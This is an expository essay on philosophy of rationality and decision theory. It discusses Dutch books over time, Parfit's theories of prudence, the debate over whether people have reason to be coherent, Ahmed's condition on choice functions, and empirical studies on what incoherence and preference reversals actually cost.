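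Rabinowicz reverses Levi's original ranking and thinks that bets over time provide the stronger argument, though only for people who will decide piecemeal. To lose her $2, Mara had to consider the rain ticket as if she had never heard of the dry one, and he doubts that anyone is really so divided at a single moment. Over time, however, people have good reasons to decide piecemeal, because planning everything in advance is a lot of work and they may lack the self-control to carry out the plan later. Conditionalization protects these people from some of the harm of having a disunified mind. Even for them, the protection may not be worth every sacrifice, and he gives Reflection as an example where it may not be.

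Hedden rejects all arguments from losses over time. He thinks that what a person ought to do depends only on her present state of mind, and that her options are the decisions she can make now. A series of actions spread over several days isn't an option, so it can't be irrational. In his example, a professor is invited to write a paper. It would be best to accept and write it, but the professor expects that if he accepted, he would never write it. Hedden concludes that the professor ought to decline, though one might criticise him for having so little control over his later self.

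This may well mean that Ruth is not irrational to take today's tickets, but it leaves open whether she has a reason to change. The professor can be right to decline and still have good reason to learn to manage his time. Ruth can decide today to drop her plan of marking down favourites. If she can keep to that decision and the bookmaker is coming, it is worth a dollar to her by her present credences. That gives her a reason to conditionalize even on Hedden's view of her options, without any premise about whether her selves must agree.

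### Aims now and the whole of a life

The dollar gives Ruth a reason today only if she cares today about what she will have tomorrow. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit contrasts two theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the Self-interest Theory, she has most reason to do whatever would be best for her life as a whole, and a benefit counts equally whether it comes tonight or in thirty years. On the Present-aim Theory, she has most reason to do whatever would best achieve her current aims, which may or may not include a comfortable old age.

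Parfit thought the Self-interest Theory sits awkwardly between the Present-aim Theory and morality. If a self-interest theorist tells Mara that she needn't bear a burden just because someone else would benefit, a present-aim theorist can ask why she should bear one *now* just because she would benefit at some other time.

Hedden adapts a case of Parfit's in which the two theories can differ about what someone should do. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist and knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give half of it to the left, and at 60 he will be able to give the other half to the right. The gifts would cancel each other out. At 20 he prefers to sign whether or not he will give to the right later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right whether or not he signed. So he gives away the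 whole inheritance, although at both ages he would rather keep it all than make both gifts. The Present-aim Theory implies that he does the right thing each time, while the Self-interest Theory implies that both gifts are mistakes if politics makes no difference to how well his life goes.

If reasons come from present desires, a person might have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want to do, or might have a reason to do something now that she knows she will have reason to undo. Thomas Nagel thought that these consequences refute the view. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) sets out Nagel's objections. Nagel argued in 1970 that to condone such consequences is to treat one's future self as less real than one's present self. He held that reasons are timeless. If it would be good for Ruth to have money on Friday, she already has a reason on Monday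 to see that she gets it.

MacIntosh replies that present desires already justify as much prudence as anyone should want. If Ruth now wants her later life to go well, she has a reason to provide for her later desires. Later desires can also affect whether someone achieves what she wants now. A writer who isn't hungry buys food because she won't be able to work this evening without it. Someone who wants a demanding career, but expects to be gripped later by a wish for children, may do better to train for an easier one. But a future desire doesn't give Ruth a reason merely because she will have it. If new values will replace her present ones as she grows older, she should serve the present ones while she has them and the new ones afterwards. By this standard, the nobleman makes no mistake at either age.

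He also argues that timeless reasons lead to contradictions. In a story by Gregory Kavka, a leader can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by coming to want to retaliate, although retaliation would be pointless slaughter. MacIntosh argues that on Nagel's theory the leader should acquire this desire, because having it would do good, and should not acquire it, because what it aims at is bad. Nagel's defenders could answer that there can be good reason to acquire a bad desire, just as Mara would have good reason to believe a falsehood about Lisbon if someone paid her a fortune to believe it. MacIntosh thinks this answer fails because Nagel also requires people to have the good desires that lead to good acts. Even if he is right, the problem is in how Nagel connects desires with actions, and it is hard to see how that shows that next year's pain gives nobody a reason today.

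A defender of the five-step argument can't easily use Nagel's view, however, because Step 1 measures losses by what the agent wants. If the agent doesn't care about next year, Nagel would say she has a reason to provide for it anyway, but that reason would come from what is good, not from her wants.

### How neutral an egoist has to be

Full neutrality about time demands more than ordinary prudence. Many people who save for old age would still rather have a long, painful operation behind them than a short one ahead. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, notes that philosophers usually criticise a bias towards the near future but accept this preference for having pain in the past. Economists often allow both biases, provided the biases don't make preferences inconsistent over time. Greene argues that both make people less successful and that rationality requires giving them up.

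Hedden reports an example devised by Tom Dougherty. A coin toss has settled whether a patient will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, or just three hours on Thursday. She doesn't know which, and on Wednesday a drug will erase her memory of any surgery on Tuesday. She cares only about pain still to come, and will accept slightly more of it on average to narrow the gap between the worse and the better case. A pill on Monday would shorten Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes if she is having two operations, and lengthen it by 31 if she is having one. A pill on Wednesday would lengthen it by 30 minutes if she is having two, and shorten it by 30 if she is having one.

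| Pain still to come | Two operations | One operation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, no pill | 5 h | 3 h |
| Monday, if she takes the pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, after Monday's pill | 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, if she takes the second pill | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

Each pill narrows the gap, so she takes both, and Thursday's surgery is a minute longer than if she had taken neither, whichever way the coin landed. If she were neutral about time, she would also count Tuesday's four hours. She would then see on Wednesday that the second pill widens the gap between the totals, to 5 hours 1 minute against 3 hours 1 minute, and she would refuse it and avoid the extra minute. She would also avoid it if she were neutral about risk, because she would then refuse the first pill, which adds a minute on average.

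### Losses that matter to Ruth and to Ivo

Suppose Ruth is an egoist who is neutral about time. A dollar or a minute of pain counts the same for her whenever it comes, so she has a reason to avoid each of the losses a trader or a pill could cause her. Hyperbolic discounting led Mara to pay $11 to exchange her vouchers and then change them back, and Ruth would have a reason to avoid that loss too.

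What she has reason to do about a loss depends on the remedy. She loses nothing by dropping her plan for wet mornings. To avoid losing money on forgotten breakfasts, she could refuse to bet on them or keep a diary, but training herself to remember every breakfast would not be worth the money it saved. Neutrality about her own good would not help someone who aims at something else. If Tomas expected to stop caring about the animal shelter and start campaigning against it, he would be in the nobleman's position.

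Ivo cares only about how things go for him today. A ticket that pays tomorrow is worth nothing to him, so the bookmaker can't sell him one on Ajax for $6. But Ivo will *sell* tickets on tomorrow's races for a few cents each, because he gets the cash today and the debts fall due later. Within a year this would ruin him, a far greater loss than Ruth's dollar. He does have a reason not to pay $12 this morning for an envelope that will pay $10 this afternoon, since he will be poorer by tonight. But if reasons depend on what he wants now, the ruin gives him no reason to stop selling tickets, because he clearly foresees it and doesn't mind. To change him, one would have to convince him, as Nagel hoped to, that tomorrow's needs already give him reasons today.

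## Whether a foreseeable loss gives the agent a reason to be coherent

Mara and Ines, unlike Ivo, mind losing money later, so it seems obvious that the prospect of a loss gives each of them a reason to avoid it. Step 2 is the stronger claim that this prospect gives them a reason to remove whatever exposes them to the loss. Mara plainly has a reason not to hand the bookmaker $2. It is less clear that she has a reason to make her credences in rain and in a dry day add up to 1, and less clear still that she has this reason on days when nobody wants to bet with her.

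Kolodny's *Why be rational?* gives three arguments against the idea that people have a general reason to comply with rational requirements. If they had one, they could create new reasons merely by adopting beliefs and intentions. It is also unclear what the reason would be. Finally, people who comply don't usually treat the requirement itself as their reason, and often they couldn't.

### Creating reasons out of nothing

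Suppose a woman intends to get a job and believes that she can get it only by assassinating her main rival. If someone intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, rationality seems to require her to intend the means. But if people ought to do whatever rationality requires, the woman ought to intend the murder. Jonathan Way, in his survey *The Normativity of Rationality*, uses this case to introduce a difficulty that philosophers often call bootstrapping, in which the woman seems to have given herself a reason for murder by forming an intention and a belief.

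It is still hard to believe that she has even *some* reason to intend the murder, though one outweighed by other reasons. Way points out that this weaker claim also makes the criticism of incoherence too mild, since there may be nothing wrong with failing to do what one has some reason to do. Akrasia raises the same problem. If believing that one ought to do something gave one a reason to do it, Huckleberry Finn would have a reason to hand Jim over just because he thinks he ought to.

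John Broome's influential solution is to change what the requirement applies to. Compare two versions of the requirement that Mara breaks:

- Narrow scope: if you believe that you ought to swim, rationality requires you to intend to swim.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you believe that you ought to swim, you intend to swim.

The narrow-scope version requires Mara to form a particular intention as soon as she has the belief. The wide-scope version only requires her to avoid having the belief without the intention, which she could do by giving up the belief. The job applicant can likewise meet a wide-scope requirement by giving up the job, so it no longer follows that she ought to intend the murder.

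A Dutch book could support only a wide-scope requirement. The bookmaker's scheme fails whenever Mara's two credences add up to 1, whether they are 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in a dry day or 0.5 in each. So the prospect of losing $2 can't give her a reason to have any particular credence in rain.

Kolodny and Mark Schroeder object that wide-scope requirements treat every way of escaping incoherence as equally good. If Mara thinks she ought to swim but doesn't intend to, it seems rational for her to form the intention, but not to drop the belief just because she doesn't intend to act on it. Kolodny concludes that at least some requirements have narrow scope, which brings back bootstrapping. Defenders of wide scope accept that one response is better and explain why with further principles. Way mentions the worry that those principles will either bring back bootstrapping themselves or make the wide-scope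 requirements redundant.

Wide-scope requirements may also lead to unwelcome conclusions in another way. Joseph Raz and Matthew Bedke start from the principle that if someone ought to do something, she has a reason to do anything that is a way of doing it. The job applicant ought to avoid incoherence, and one way of avoiding it is to intend the murder, so she has a reason to intend it after all. Broome replies that the principle has absurd consequences even without his requirement. It implies that if you ought to avoid being hungry this afternoon, you have a reason to kill yourself, because you wouldn't be hungry if you were dead.

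In a harder case from Kieran Setiya, a man intends to smoke, believes that he must buy cigarettes in order to smoke, and is psychologically incapable of giving up either attitude. He can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take the only means of doing what he ought, then he ought to intend to buy them. Patricia Greenspan answers that nobody has intentions they can't give up. Others restrict the requirement to be coherent or the principle about means. Setiya thinks that the requirement is about belief. Someone who intends to smoke believes that he will, and he can't consistently believe that he will smoke, that he will smoke only if he buys cigarettes, and that he won't buy any. But people can apparently intend things that they don't believe they will do. Michael Bratman might intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home, although he knows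 that he tends to ride home on autopilot once he is on his bicycle. He would still be irrational if he didn't intend to take the route that passes the store.

Step 2 avoids some of this trouble because its reasons come from losses. If the smoker wishes that he didn't want to smoke, he loses nothing he cares about on reflection by failing to buy cigarettes, and he may gain a good deal. Step 2 then gives him no reason to become coherent, and so no reason to buy cigarettes. But a defender who says this gives up the claim that everyone always has a reason to be coherent.

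### What the reason could be

Kolodny considers two possible reasons to comply with rational requirements. The first is that complying is a means to other things a person ought to do. But the job applicant could comply by intending to murder her rival, without thereby doing anything else she ought to do. The second is that complying is part of what it is to have beliefs and intentions. But Mara has beliefs and intentions on Monday morning even though she is incoherent then.

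Appealing to the benefits of being *disposed* to comply helps only a little. Kolodny argued in a later paper that even these benefits are less clear than they look, and they wouldn't explain why Mara should avoid incoherence every time. Because of this gap, Broome suspended judgement about whether people have any reason to do what rationality requires. Benjamin Kiesewetter likewise thinks instrumental reasons to be rational depend on circumstances that may be missing in a particular case.

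Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood think that Broome and Kolodny are making a mistake that H. A. Prichard diagnosed in moral philosophy a century ago. Philosophers kept failing to find a reason to be moral that would convert a rational egoist. Prichard thought that there are reasons to be moral, but that they are internal to morality, so an egoist can't appreciate them. If the reasons to be rational are similarly internal to rationality, we should expect a search outside rationality to miss them.

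Way finds the comparison only partly convincing. We can name many reasons to be moral. You should send a friend a postcard because you promised to, and you shouldn't eat the sandwich in the office fridge because it is someone else's lunch. Nobody has a similar list for coherence. Kolodny finds it "outlandish" to rank psychic tidiness alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge as something worth having for its own sake. Even someone who doesn't want to convert a sceptic should be able to explain what is wrong with incoherence.

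Even if Hussain and Southwood are right, their reply can't support the five-step argument. If coherence has its own authority, Mara ought to be coherent whatever she wants and whether or not she loses money.

The objection about contingency is weaker against step 2 than against a general reason to be rational. Step 2 applies only to a person who is liable to lose something, so cases in which incoherence does no harm don't count against it. Her reason to be coherent depends on what she is likely to face, but not on what in particular she wants. A bookmaker at the door gives Mara a reason whether she cares about her own comfort or, like Tomas, about an animal shelter. But if he never comes, or if a benefactor is offering money to people with incoherent odds, the reason disappears, whatever she wants.

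### Pressure that comes from one's own beliefs

If people have no general reason to be coherent, we need another explanation of why incoherence seems so clearly wrong. Kolodny offers one that he calls the Transparency Account, on which saying that rationality requires Mara to swim just means that she believes she has conclusive reason to swim. She feels pressure to get up because she believes she has a reason to. If she is right, that reason is her bad back rather than the need to be coherent, and if she is wrong, she only seems to have a reason.

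This fits Kolodny's observation that people don't treat rational requirements as reasons. When Mara considers whether to get up and swim, she thinks about her back. It would be strange if she swam to make her intentions fit her beliefs.

Kolodny also thinks that incoherence is a reliable sign that something else is wrong. If someone believes both that a bus is coming and that it isn't, at least one of those beliefs goes against the balance of the evidence, because the evidence can't favour both. That belief would be just as faulty without the other. Likewise, Mara's evidence can't make both rain and a dry day more likely than not, so at least one of her credences of 0.6 is too high. A loss of $2 may bring this to her attention, but if Kolodny is right, her reason to revise the credence comes from the weather forecast.

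A separate fault is harder to find in someone whose plans conflict. A teacher intends to finish his grading tonight and to watch a film, although he believes he can't do both. Either would be a good way to spend the evening. Kolodny suggests that if the teacher has good evidence that he can't do both, he shouldn't have both intentions. If he believes it only because he is too pessimistic about how long the grading will take, Kolodny can criticise the pessimism, but Way thinks we may also want to criticise the combination of attitudes. Ines's preferences are similar to the teacher's plans. She can give a reason for each, so if anything is wrong with them, it is how they combine.

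According to Southwood, Kolodny's account explains the authority of rationality away. It turns requirements into descriptions of what people believe, and a description of Mara's beliefs doesn't require anything of her. Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, agrees about Kolodny's account but thinks a similar one, which Derek Parfit and Schroeder defend, avoids the problem. On their view, a person is rationally required to do what she would have conclusive reason to do if her beliefs were true. Suppose a man wants a gin and mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. He may be rationally required to take a sip, because if the glass held gin he would have a good reason to drink from it.

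Way tests both accounts by imagining a philosopher who thinks there are no reasons for anything. She could accept Kolodny's account, because she doesn't deny that people *believe* they have reasons. But she would have to reject the other account, because on her view the man would have no reason to drink even if the glass did hold gin. So the other account gives rationality some real authority.

But the man with the petrol has no reason to drink it, despite that authority. Even if Way is right that rationality is genuinely normative, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to do what it requires in a particular case, and step 2 is the claim that Mara *has* a reason. On either account, she has one when the bookmaker is actually at the door, but the $2 at stake provides it.

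### Choices that a person would want to escape

Step 2 needs an argument that starts from an incoherent person's own aims and ends with a criticism that she has to accept. Arif Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, defines rationality so that such an argument is always available. He wants an answer to "Why should I be rational?" that an irrational person could recognise as a reason to change. He follows the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who describes behaviour as irrational if one can hope to change it by talking to the person. Ahmed therefore doesn't count a pattern of choice as irrational if no amount of explanation would change it.

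He represents a person's dispositions by a choice function, C. For any set of options, C gives the options she might take if she had to take exactly one. The options can be final outcomes, such as the dishes on a menu, or further choices, such as two restaurants with different menus. A series of choices is a decision tree, T, and T* is the set of all the final outcomes in it. Two sets then matter:

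- C(T*) contains the outcomes she might pick if she could choose directly from everything in the tree.
- C*(T) contains the outcomes she might reach by making her own choices through the tree.

A person is rational, by Ahmed's definition, if and only if for every possible tree

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*)

In words, anything she might end up with is something she would have been prepared to choose outright at the start.

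Vera breaks this condition. Given any two amounts of wine, she always takes the larger. But in a single choice between no glass, one glass and two, she would take one. At a party, the host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, offers her another.

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Everything in the tree, T* | 0, 1 or 2 glasses |
| What she would choose outright, C(T*) | 1 glass |
| What she might end up with, C*(T) | 0 or 2 glasses |

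If she refuses the first glass, she has none. If she accepts it, she then chooses between stopping at one and having two, and she takes two. She can't get the single glass she wants, although the host would let her stop. She knows all the relevant facts, and only her own choices stand in her way. Ahmed thinks she must find this unsatisfactory, because she is frustrating her own aim.

Now suppose that before the party the host offers to serve her one glass and no more. This gives her no outcome that wasn't already available, but if she can foresee her own choices, she will accept. Ahmed proves that the same is true of everyone who breaks his condition and is *foresighted*. By this he means that whenever some of a person's options would lead only to outcomes in C(T*), she takes one of those options. The proof runs as follows:

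1. Suppose a foresighted person breaks the condition. Then there is a tree T in which she might end up with an outcome that is not in C(T*).
2. Take any outcome z that is in C(T*). Offer her a choice between going through T in her own way and having z for certain. Call this larger tree S.
3. Since z was already one of the outcomes in T, the outcomes in S are the same as those in T. So S* = T*, and C(S*) = C(T*).
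4. Having z for certain leads only to z, which is in C(S*). Going through T might lead to something outside C(S*).
5. Only one of her options therefore leads solely to outcomes she would choose outright, and because she is foresighted, she takes it. She strictly prefers to be bound.

Foresight alone doesn't make Vera rational. At the party, accepting the first glass leads to two and refusing it leads to none, so she can't use her foresight to get the one glass she wants. It helps only when someone offers to bind her to one glass. Ahmed says informally that such a person would pay for this, but his proof covers only a free offer, because a fee would change the outcomes. The informal claim is reasonable if the fee is small enough, since Vera would presumably rather have one glass and be a cent poorer than have two.

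Conversely, if someone satisfies the condition, no series of choices can leave her with an outcome she would have refused if offered it directly. Others may think she has done badly, but she can say that she always ends up with something she finds acceptable.

### Cycles and Tuesdays

The condition is weaker than most decision theorists would like, and it permits some cyclic preferences. Ines's preferences between pairs of contracts don't settle what she would accept if the dean put all three in front of her. Suppose that she would then accept either A or B:

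| On offer | What she would accept |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A or B |

The dean might divide the contracts into menus, which can overlap, and ask her to pick a menu and then a contract from it. At least one menu must include B. If it contains only B, or B and C, she will take B. If it contains A and B, she will take A, and if it contains all three, she will take A or B. So she can always pick a menu that leads to a contract she would have accepted at the start. Ahmed proves that a person with such tastes can do the same in longer decision trees, provided she chooses sensibly between menus.

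Suppose instead that Ines would accept only A when all three contracts were available. The dean can then offer her one menu with A and C and another with B and C. She will take C from the first and B from the second, so she can't get A whichever menu she picks. She breaks the condition, and choosing more carefully between menus won't help, because her tastes cause the problem. In general, if a person's strict preferences among three options form a cycle, she can satisfy the condition if and only if she would accept at least two of the three when all are available.

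This has the odd consequence that Ines, in the table, is prepared to take B when C is also available, but not when only A and B are. Ahmed compares her to someone who would accept either fruit or ice cream from a menu that also has cheese, but who refuses ice cream once the cheese has gone. Most theories of choice rule this out. Ahmed agrees that it is odd, but thinks nothing one could say to such a person would show that she is frustrating her own aims.

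The same tolerance yields an attractive answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Quinn. Once a week for 100 weeks, a man can accept an irreversible increase in pain, too small to notice, in return for $10,000. Each week, he prefers accepting to stopping. But if he accepts every time, he will be a millionaire in constant agony, which he would never choose from the full range of outcomes. On the standard view, his tastes are irrational, whereas Ahmed finds them acceptable but holds that he must turn down the money in at least one week. He can do this without persuading himself that he feels the difference between one week and the next.

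What Ahmed allows in another of Parfit's examples is harder to accept. On any day, a man cares equally about his welfare on that day and on every future day, except future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He will pay for an anaesthetic for an operation next Monday but not for one next Tuesday, however cheap the anaesthetic and however painful the operation. Parfit thinks this Future-Tuesday Indifference is irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

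Ahmed agrees that it is no reason but denies that the man needs one. Some people prefer avocado to broccoli and others the reverse, and nobody can argue them out of their preference by pointing out that they have no reason for it. Ahmed says that lacking a reason to keep a pattern of choice isn't the same as having a reason to switch to another.

But the man does seem exploitable. Suppose he has to endure 50 minutes of pain on Tuesday afternoon and 50 on Wednesday afternoon. On Monday, someone offers to take 10 minutes off Wednesday in exchange for 12 more on Tuesday. He accepts, since he doesn't yet care about Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when he does care about it, someone offers to move 11 minutes from that afternoon to Wednesday, and he is indifferent to the change.

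| Minutes of pain | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| After Monday's exchange | 62 | 40 |
| After Tuesday's exchange | 51 | 51 |

He ends up with an extra minute on both days. Ahmed replies that the exchanges exploit a conflict between the man's choice functions on Monday and Tuesday, and reveal nothing wrong with either. If the man were consistent and didn't care about Tuesdays even when they came, he would refuse to move any pain to Wednesday. So the exchanges don't support Parfit's complaint that the man has no reason for his indifference. A man who foresaw Tuesday's exchange could also protect himself by refusing Monday's, because on Monday he already prefers 50 minutes of pain on Wednesday to 51.

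Many readers will think that anyone who refuses a cheap anaesthetic because of the day of the week has gone badly wrong. They may be right, but they can't show it by pointing to something he wants and fails to get. If step 2 relies only on such failures, it doesn't apply to the man who never cares about Tuesdays.

### Whether foresight leads Ines into the pump

In Rabinowicz's pump, the dean makes three offers however Ines answers. She treats each offer as a choice between the two outcomes she foresees, and so she pays 3 cents for a contract she could have kept.

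Ahmed thinks that she is not bound to reason in this sophisticated way. She could instead consider every outcome that is still possible. Suppose that with A, C−1, B−2 and A−3 all available, she would accept any of them except A−3, which is A minus 3 cents. With A no longer available, she would accept any of the other three. At the first offer, she can see that accepting might lead to A−3, while refusing rules it out because she could then make at most two trades. So she refuses. She will still pay a cent or two later, but for a different contract, and she will end up with an outcome she was prepared to accept from the start.

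Comparing outcomes two at a time gives the same answer as considering all of them together if two standard principles of choice hold: an outcome a person rejects in a pair is never acceptable to her in a larger set, and she always prefers the outcomes she accepts from a set to those she rejects. But Ines's cyclic preferences already violate these principles, so using them to argue against her assumes what the money pump was meant to prove.

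Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's later pump, in which Ines pays a cent at the start to keep A, fails for the same reason. If she would accept A or B from the full set of outcomes, she should refuse to pay to guard against her own later choices, because she can go on to take B for nothing.

A defender of the standard pump can answer that some of the outcomes Ines considers are not really available to her. Suppose she has accepted the first offer and is now considering the second. If she accepts, she will end up with A−3, and if she refuses, with B−2. She won't get C−1 in either case, since she would always pay another cent to swap it for B−2. If the dean asked her to choose only between A−3 and B−2, she would take A−3. It is strange to choose differently because the tree also contains an outcome she knows she will pass up. Ramsey's complaint about incoherent gamblers applies to her too, since her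 choice depends on how the dean presents the options.

Ahmed can reply that C−1 is available, because nothing but Ines's own will prevents her from choosing it. The two sides disagree about whether a deliberating person should treat her own later choices as fixed facts, like the weather, or as still up to her. Hedden's professor treated his as fixed when he declined an invitation because he expected never to write the paper. Ines's preferences don't settle which she should do, so a critic who appeals only to them can't show that she has made a mistake.

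The defender can also ask what it means for Ines to prefer A to B. For Ahmed, it means only that she would take A if B were the alternative. If it means instead that she judges A *better*, then when she accepts B although she could have A, she knowingly takes something she thinks worse. But with all three contracts on offer she can't avoid this, since she always judges one of the others better than the one she takes. That may be a good reason to think her judgements are confused, but it doesn't show that she would get more of what she wants by paying the dean.

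Finally, one could reject Ahmed's starting point, which he says is open to question and which he won't defend. Perhaps some people are irrational even though nobody could talk them out of it. But a defender of the five-step argument can't say this, because step 2 has to offer Ines a reason that depends on what she wants.

### How much coherence the losses support

Ahmed's condition counts more strongly against Leo than against Ines. Leo would choose outright to go through with the final draw, but if he reaches it he will take the $1 million instead. His own choices therefore give him the prospect he would have rejected. He is in the same position as Vera, and he too has a reason to be bound.

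In an appendix, Ahmed shows that the condition supports a principle close to independence. Suppose a woman will get one treat if it rains and another if it is dry. If the treat for rain is cake, she prefers tea to coffee for a dry day, but if it is soup, she prefers coffee. Now suppose she can wait to choose a drink until she knows that it is dry. If she then takes tea when the treat for rain was soup, or coffee when it was cake, she gets a combination that she would not have chosen at the start.

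The proof assumes that she makes the same choice of drink in both cases. Ahmed builds this in by letting a choice function depend only on what lies ahead in the tree, and once it is dry, neither cake nor soup lies ahead. A woman who remembers which treat she might have had, and chooses her drink accordingly, can keep her preferences and still get what she wants. Felix used his memory of the pepperoni pizza in the same way. So step 2 supports independence only for people who don't let such memories affect their choices. Gustafsson also had to assume that people choose this way. Ahmed finds it odd that his condition supports independence, which is far from obvious, while apparently leaving transitivity optional.

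Mara's credences raise a different difficulty. Suppose that she can put off her choice between the certain $11 and the ticket until she knows the weather, and then take either the $11 or whatever the ticket pays. There are four ways she might end up:

| If it rains | If it is dry | Her valuation today |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | $11 | 11 |
| $10 | $9 | 11.4 |
| $11 | $9 | 12 |
| $10 | $11 | 12.6 |

If she waits, she will take the $11 whether or not it rains. But if she could choose today from all four rows, she would choose the last, which pays a dollar less if it rains and no more if it is dry. So she breaks Ahmed's condition. If she is foresighted, she will ask someone to bind her to the last row, and doing so can only lose her money.

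Foresight helped Vera because she had reason to protect her settled view that one glass was enough, but Mara's foresight protects her mistake. Ahmed's condition correctly classes Mara's choices as incoherent, but her preference for being bound doesn't show her which of them to correct. To do that, she has to notice that she counted the certain $11 only once, although she would get it in both kinds of weather. The dollar she stands to lose gives her a reason to look for the error, and she would recognise that reason even if she didn't care about coherence at all.

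Ahmed's condition also covers decision trees that nobody will ever face. He says that a person who breaks it "cannot be indifferent to this argument", and at the party Vera can't be. But suppose she drinks only at home, where she chooses from all the amounts at once before pouring, takes one glass and enjoys it. She can admit that a host could frustrate her by offering one glass at a time, but reply that she never goes to parties. The strength of her reason to change depends only on how likely she is to have to go to one and how much she dislikes having a second glass.

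## What incoherence and weak self-control cost in practice

The strength of Mara's reason to mend her credences, like that of Vera's reason to change, depends on how much she stands to lose and how likely she is to lose it. If there is a one in a hundred chance that a bookmaker will sell Mara her two tickets this year, protection against him is worth 2 cents to her. So Step 2 could be true of nearly everyone even if most people's reason is too weak to be worth acting on. How weak it is depends on what people actually lose, which psychologists and economists have tried to measure.

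### Looking for victims

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for people who had lost something by being incoherent. They started with cyclic preferences like Ines's and found 107 articles that linked such preferences to money pumps or Dutch books. None described a real person being repeatedly exploited through cyclic choices among three or more options.

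They had a little more luck with an inconsistency that psychologists call preference reversal, though it has nothing to do with time. In a typical experiment, people consider two bets:

- The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

When a safe bet and a long shot are each worth about $3.85 on average, many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a woman prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buy that from her for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

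Of the 1,036 articles that Arkes and colleagues found on this subject, only four tested whether people lost money by it. One of them, *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), put participants through trades like these whenever their choices and prices disagreed. Reversals fell from 39 to 5 when trading was limited to two rounds, and from 55 to 1 after three rounds in a group with no limit. Two of the other studies had similar results. In the fourth, trading cut the average cost of a reversal by 39 percent but didn't make reversals any rarer.

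Chu and Chu's experiment shows how quickly people stop exposing themselves to money pumps once it costs them money. It doesn't show that people walk into them voluntarily, because the participants had no choice about the trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that the participants also avoided the mistake with new bets. But Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about everyday life, where people seldom meet an open money pump except in a confidence trick. They think people protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring doorstep offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. In their own experiment, participants traded repeatedly in a market where nobody set out to pump them, and the preference reversals did not disappear.

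These results make the danger look small. Someone who notices she is losing money soon learns to stop, and an inconsistent person loses nothing to traders if none of them exploit her. But she might still be losing money without noticing, for instance by regularly overpaying for long shots, and experiments that test only for money pumps would not detect this.

Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people less rich or less healthy, or their beliefs less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets as if two things were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. An earlier experiment with real payoffs found much the same. A woman who bets on "rain and wind" when she could have bet on "rain" at the same price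 gives up part of her chance of winning, and nobody has to trick her into it. This is the closest case they found to Mara's mistake of choosing a ticket worth at most $10 over a certain $11.

Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or they may have found none and been unable to publish that result.

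### Coherent and wrong

Incoherence may also do little harm compared with false beliefs. Arkes and colleagues compare two people. One is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1 percent sure that it does. The other is 99.9 percent sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1 percent sure that it doesn't. Only the first is coherent, but the second is far more likely to take the right medicine.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for a connection between coherence and accuracy among 125 academics, almost all economists. They asked for estimates about a screening test for prostate cancer, such as how common the disease is and how often the test misses it. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under the laws of probability, and how close they came to the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had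 the least accurate beliefs.

Berg and colleagues found no sign that the inconsistent economists lost anything. But the men's beliefs about the test also did not explain whether they had taken it. If those beliefs had so little influence on the decision, a fault in them could hardly have caused a bad decision, so the study provides little evidence about people who do act on their credences.

In another study that Arkes and colleagues describe, more than 800 people made 72 choices each. Those whose preferences were inconsistent over time, or violated expected utility theory, earned more on average than the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income, success at school and attitudes to risk. But money isn't the right measure for every participant. A consistently impatient person will earn less than someone who waits half the time, yet she may be getting exactly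 what she wants.

### What a shopper overpays

Economists can use ordinary purchases to estimate losses, without asking anyone about their preferences. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a simple example, adapted here to fruit. A shopper buys one apple and two pears in the first week, when pears are expensive, and two apples and one pear in the second week, when apples are expensive.

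| | Week 1: apples $1, pears $2 | Week 2: apples $2, pears $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One apple and two pears | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Two apples and one pear | $4 | $5 (bought) |

Each week she paid $5 when the other basket would have cost $4. Because she paid extra, she seems to prefer the basket with more pears in the first week and the other basket in the second. A trader who knew her habits could buy each basket in the week when it cost $4 and sell it to her for $5 in the week when she wanted it. He would make $2, which is 20 percent of the $10 she spent. Economists call this percentage the money pump index.

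The trader is imaginary, but the shopper may really have lost the $2, because she could have had the same fruit over the two weeks for $8 instead of $10. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most such a trader could extract from her equals the least she must have overpaid for the satisfaction she got, whatever her tastes. The proof assumes that her tastes stay the same and that her total satisfaction is the sum of each week's. If she bought the extra pears in the first week because her sister was visiting, she wasted nothing.

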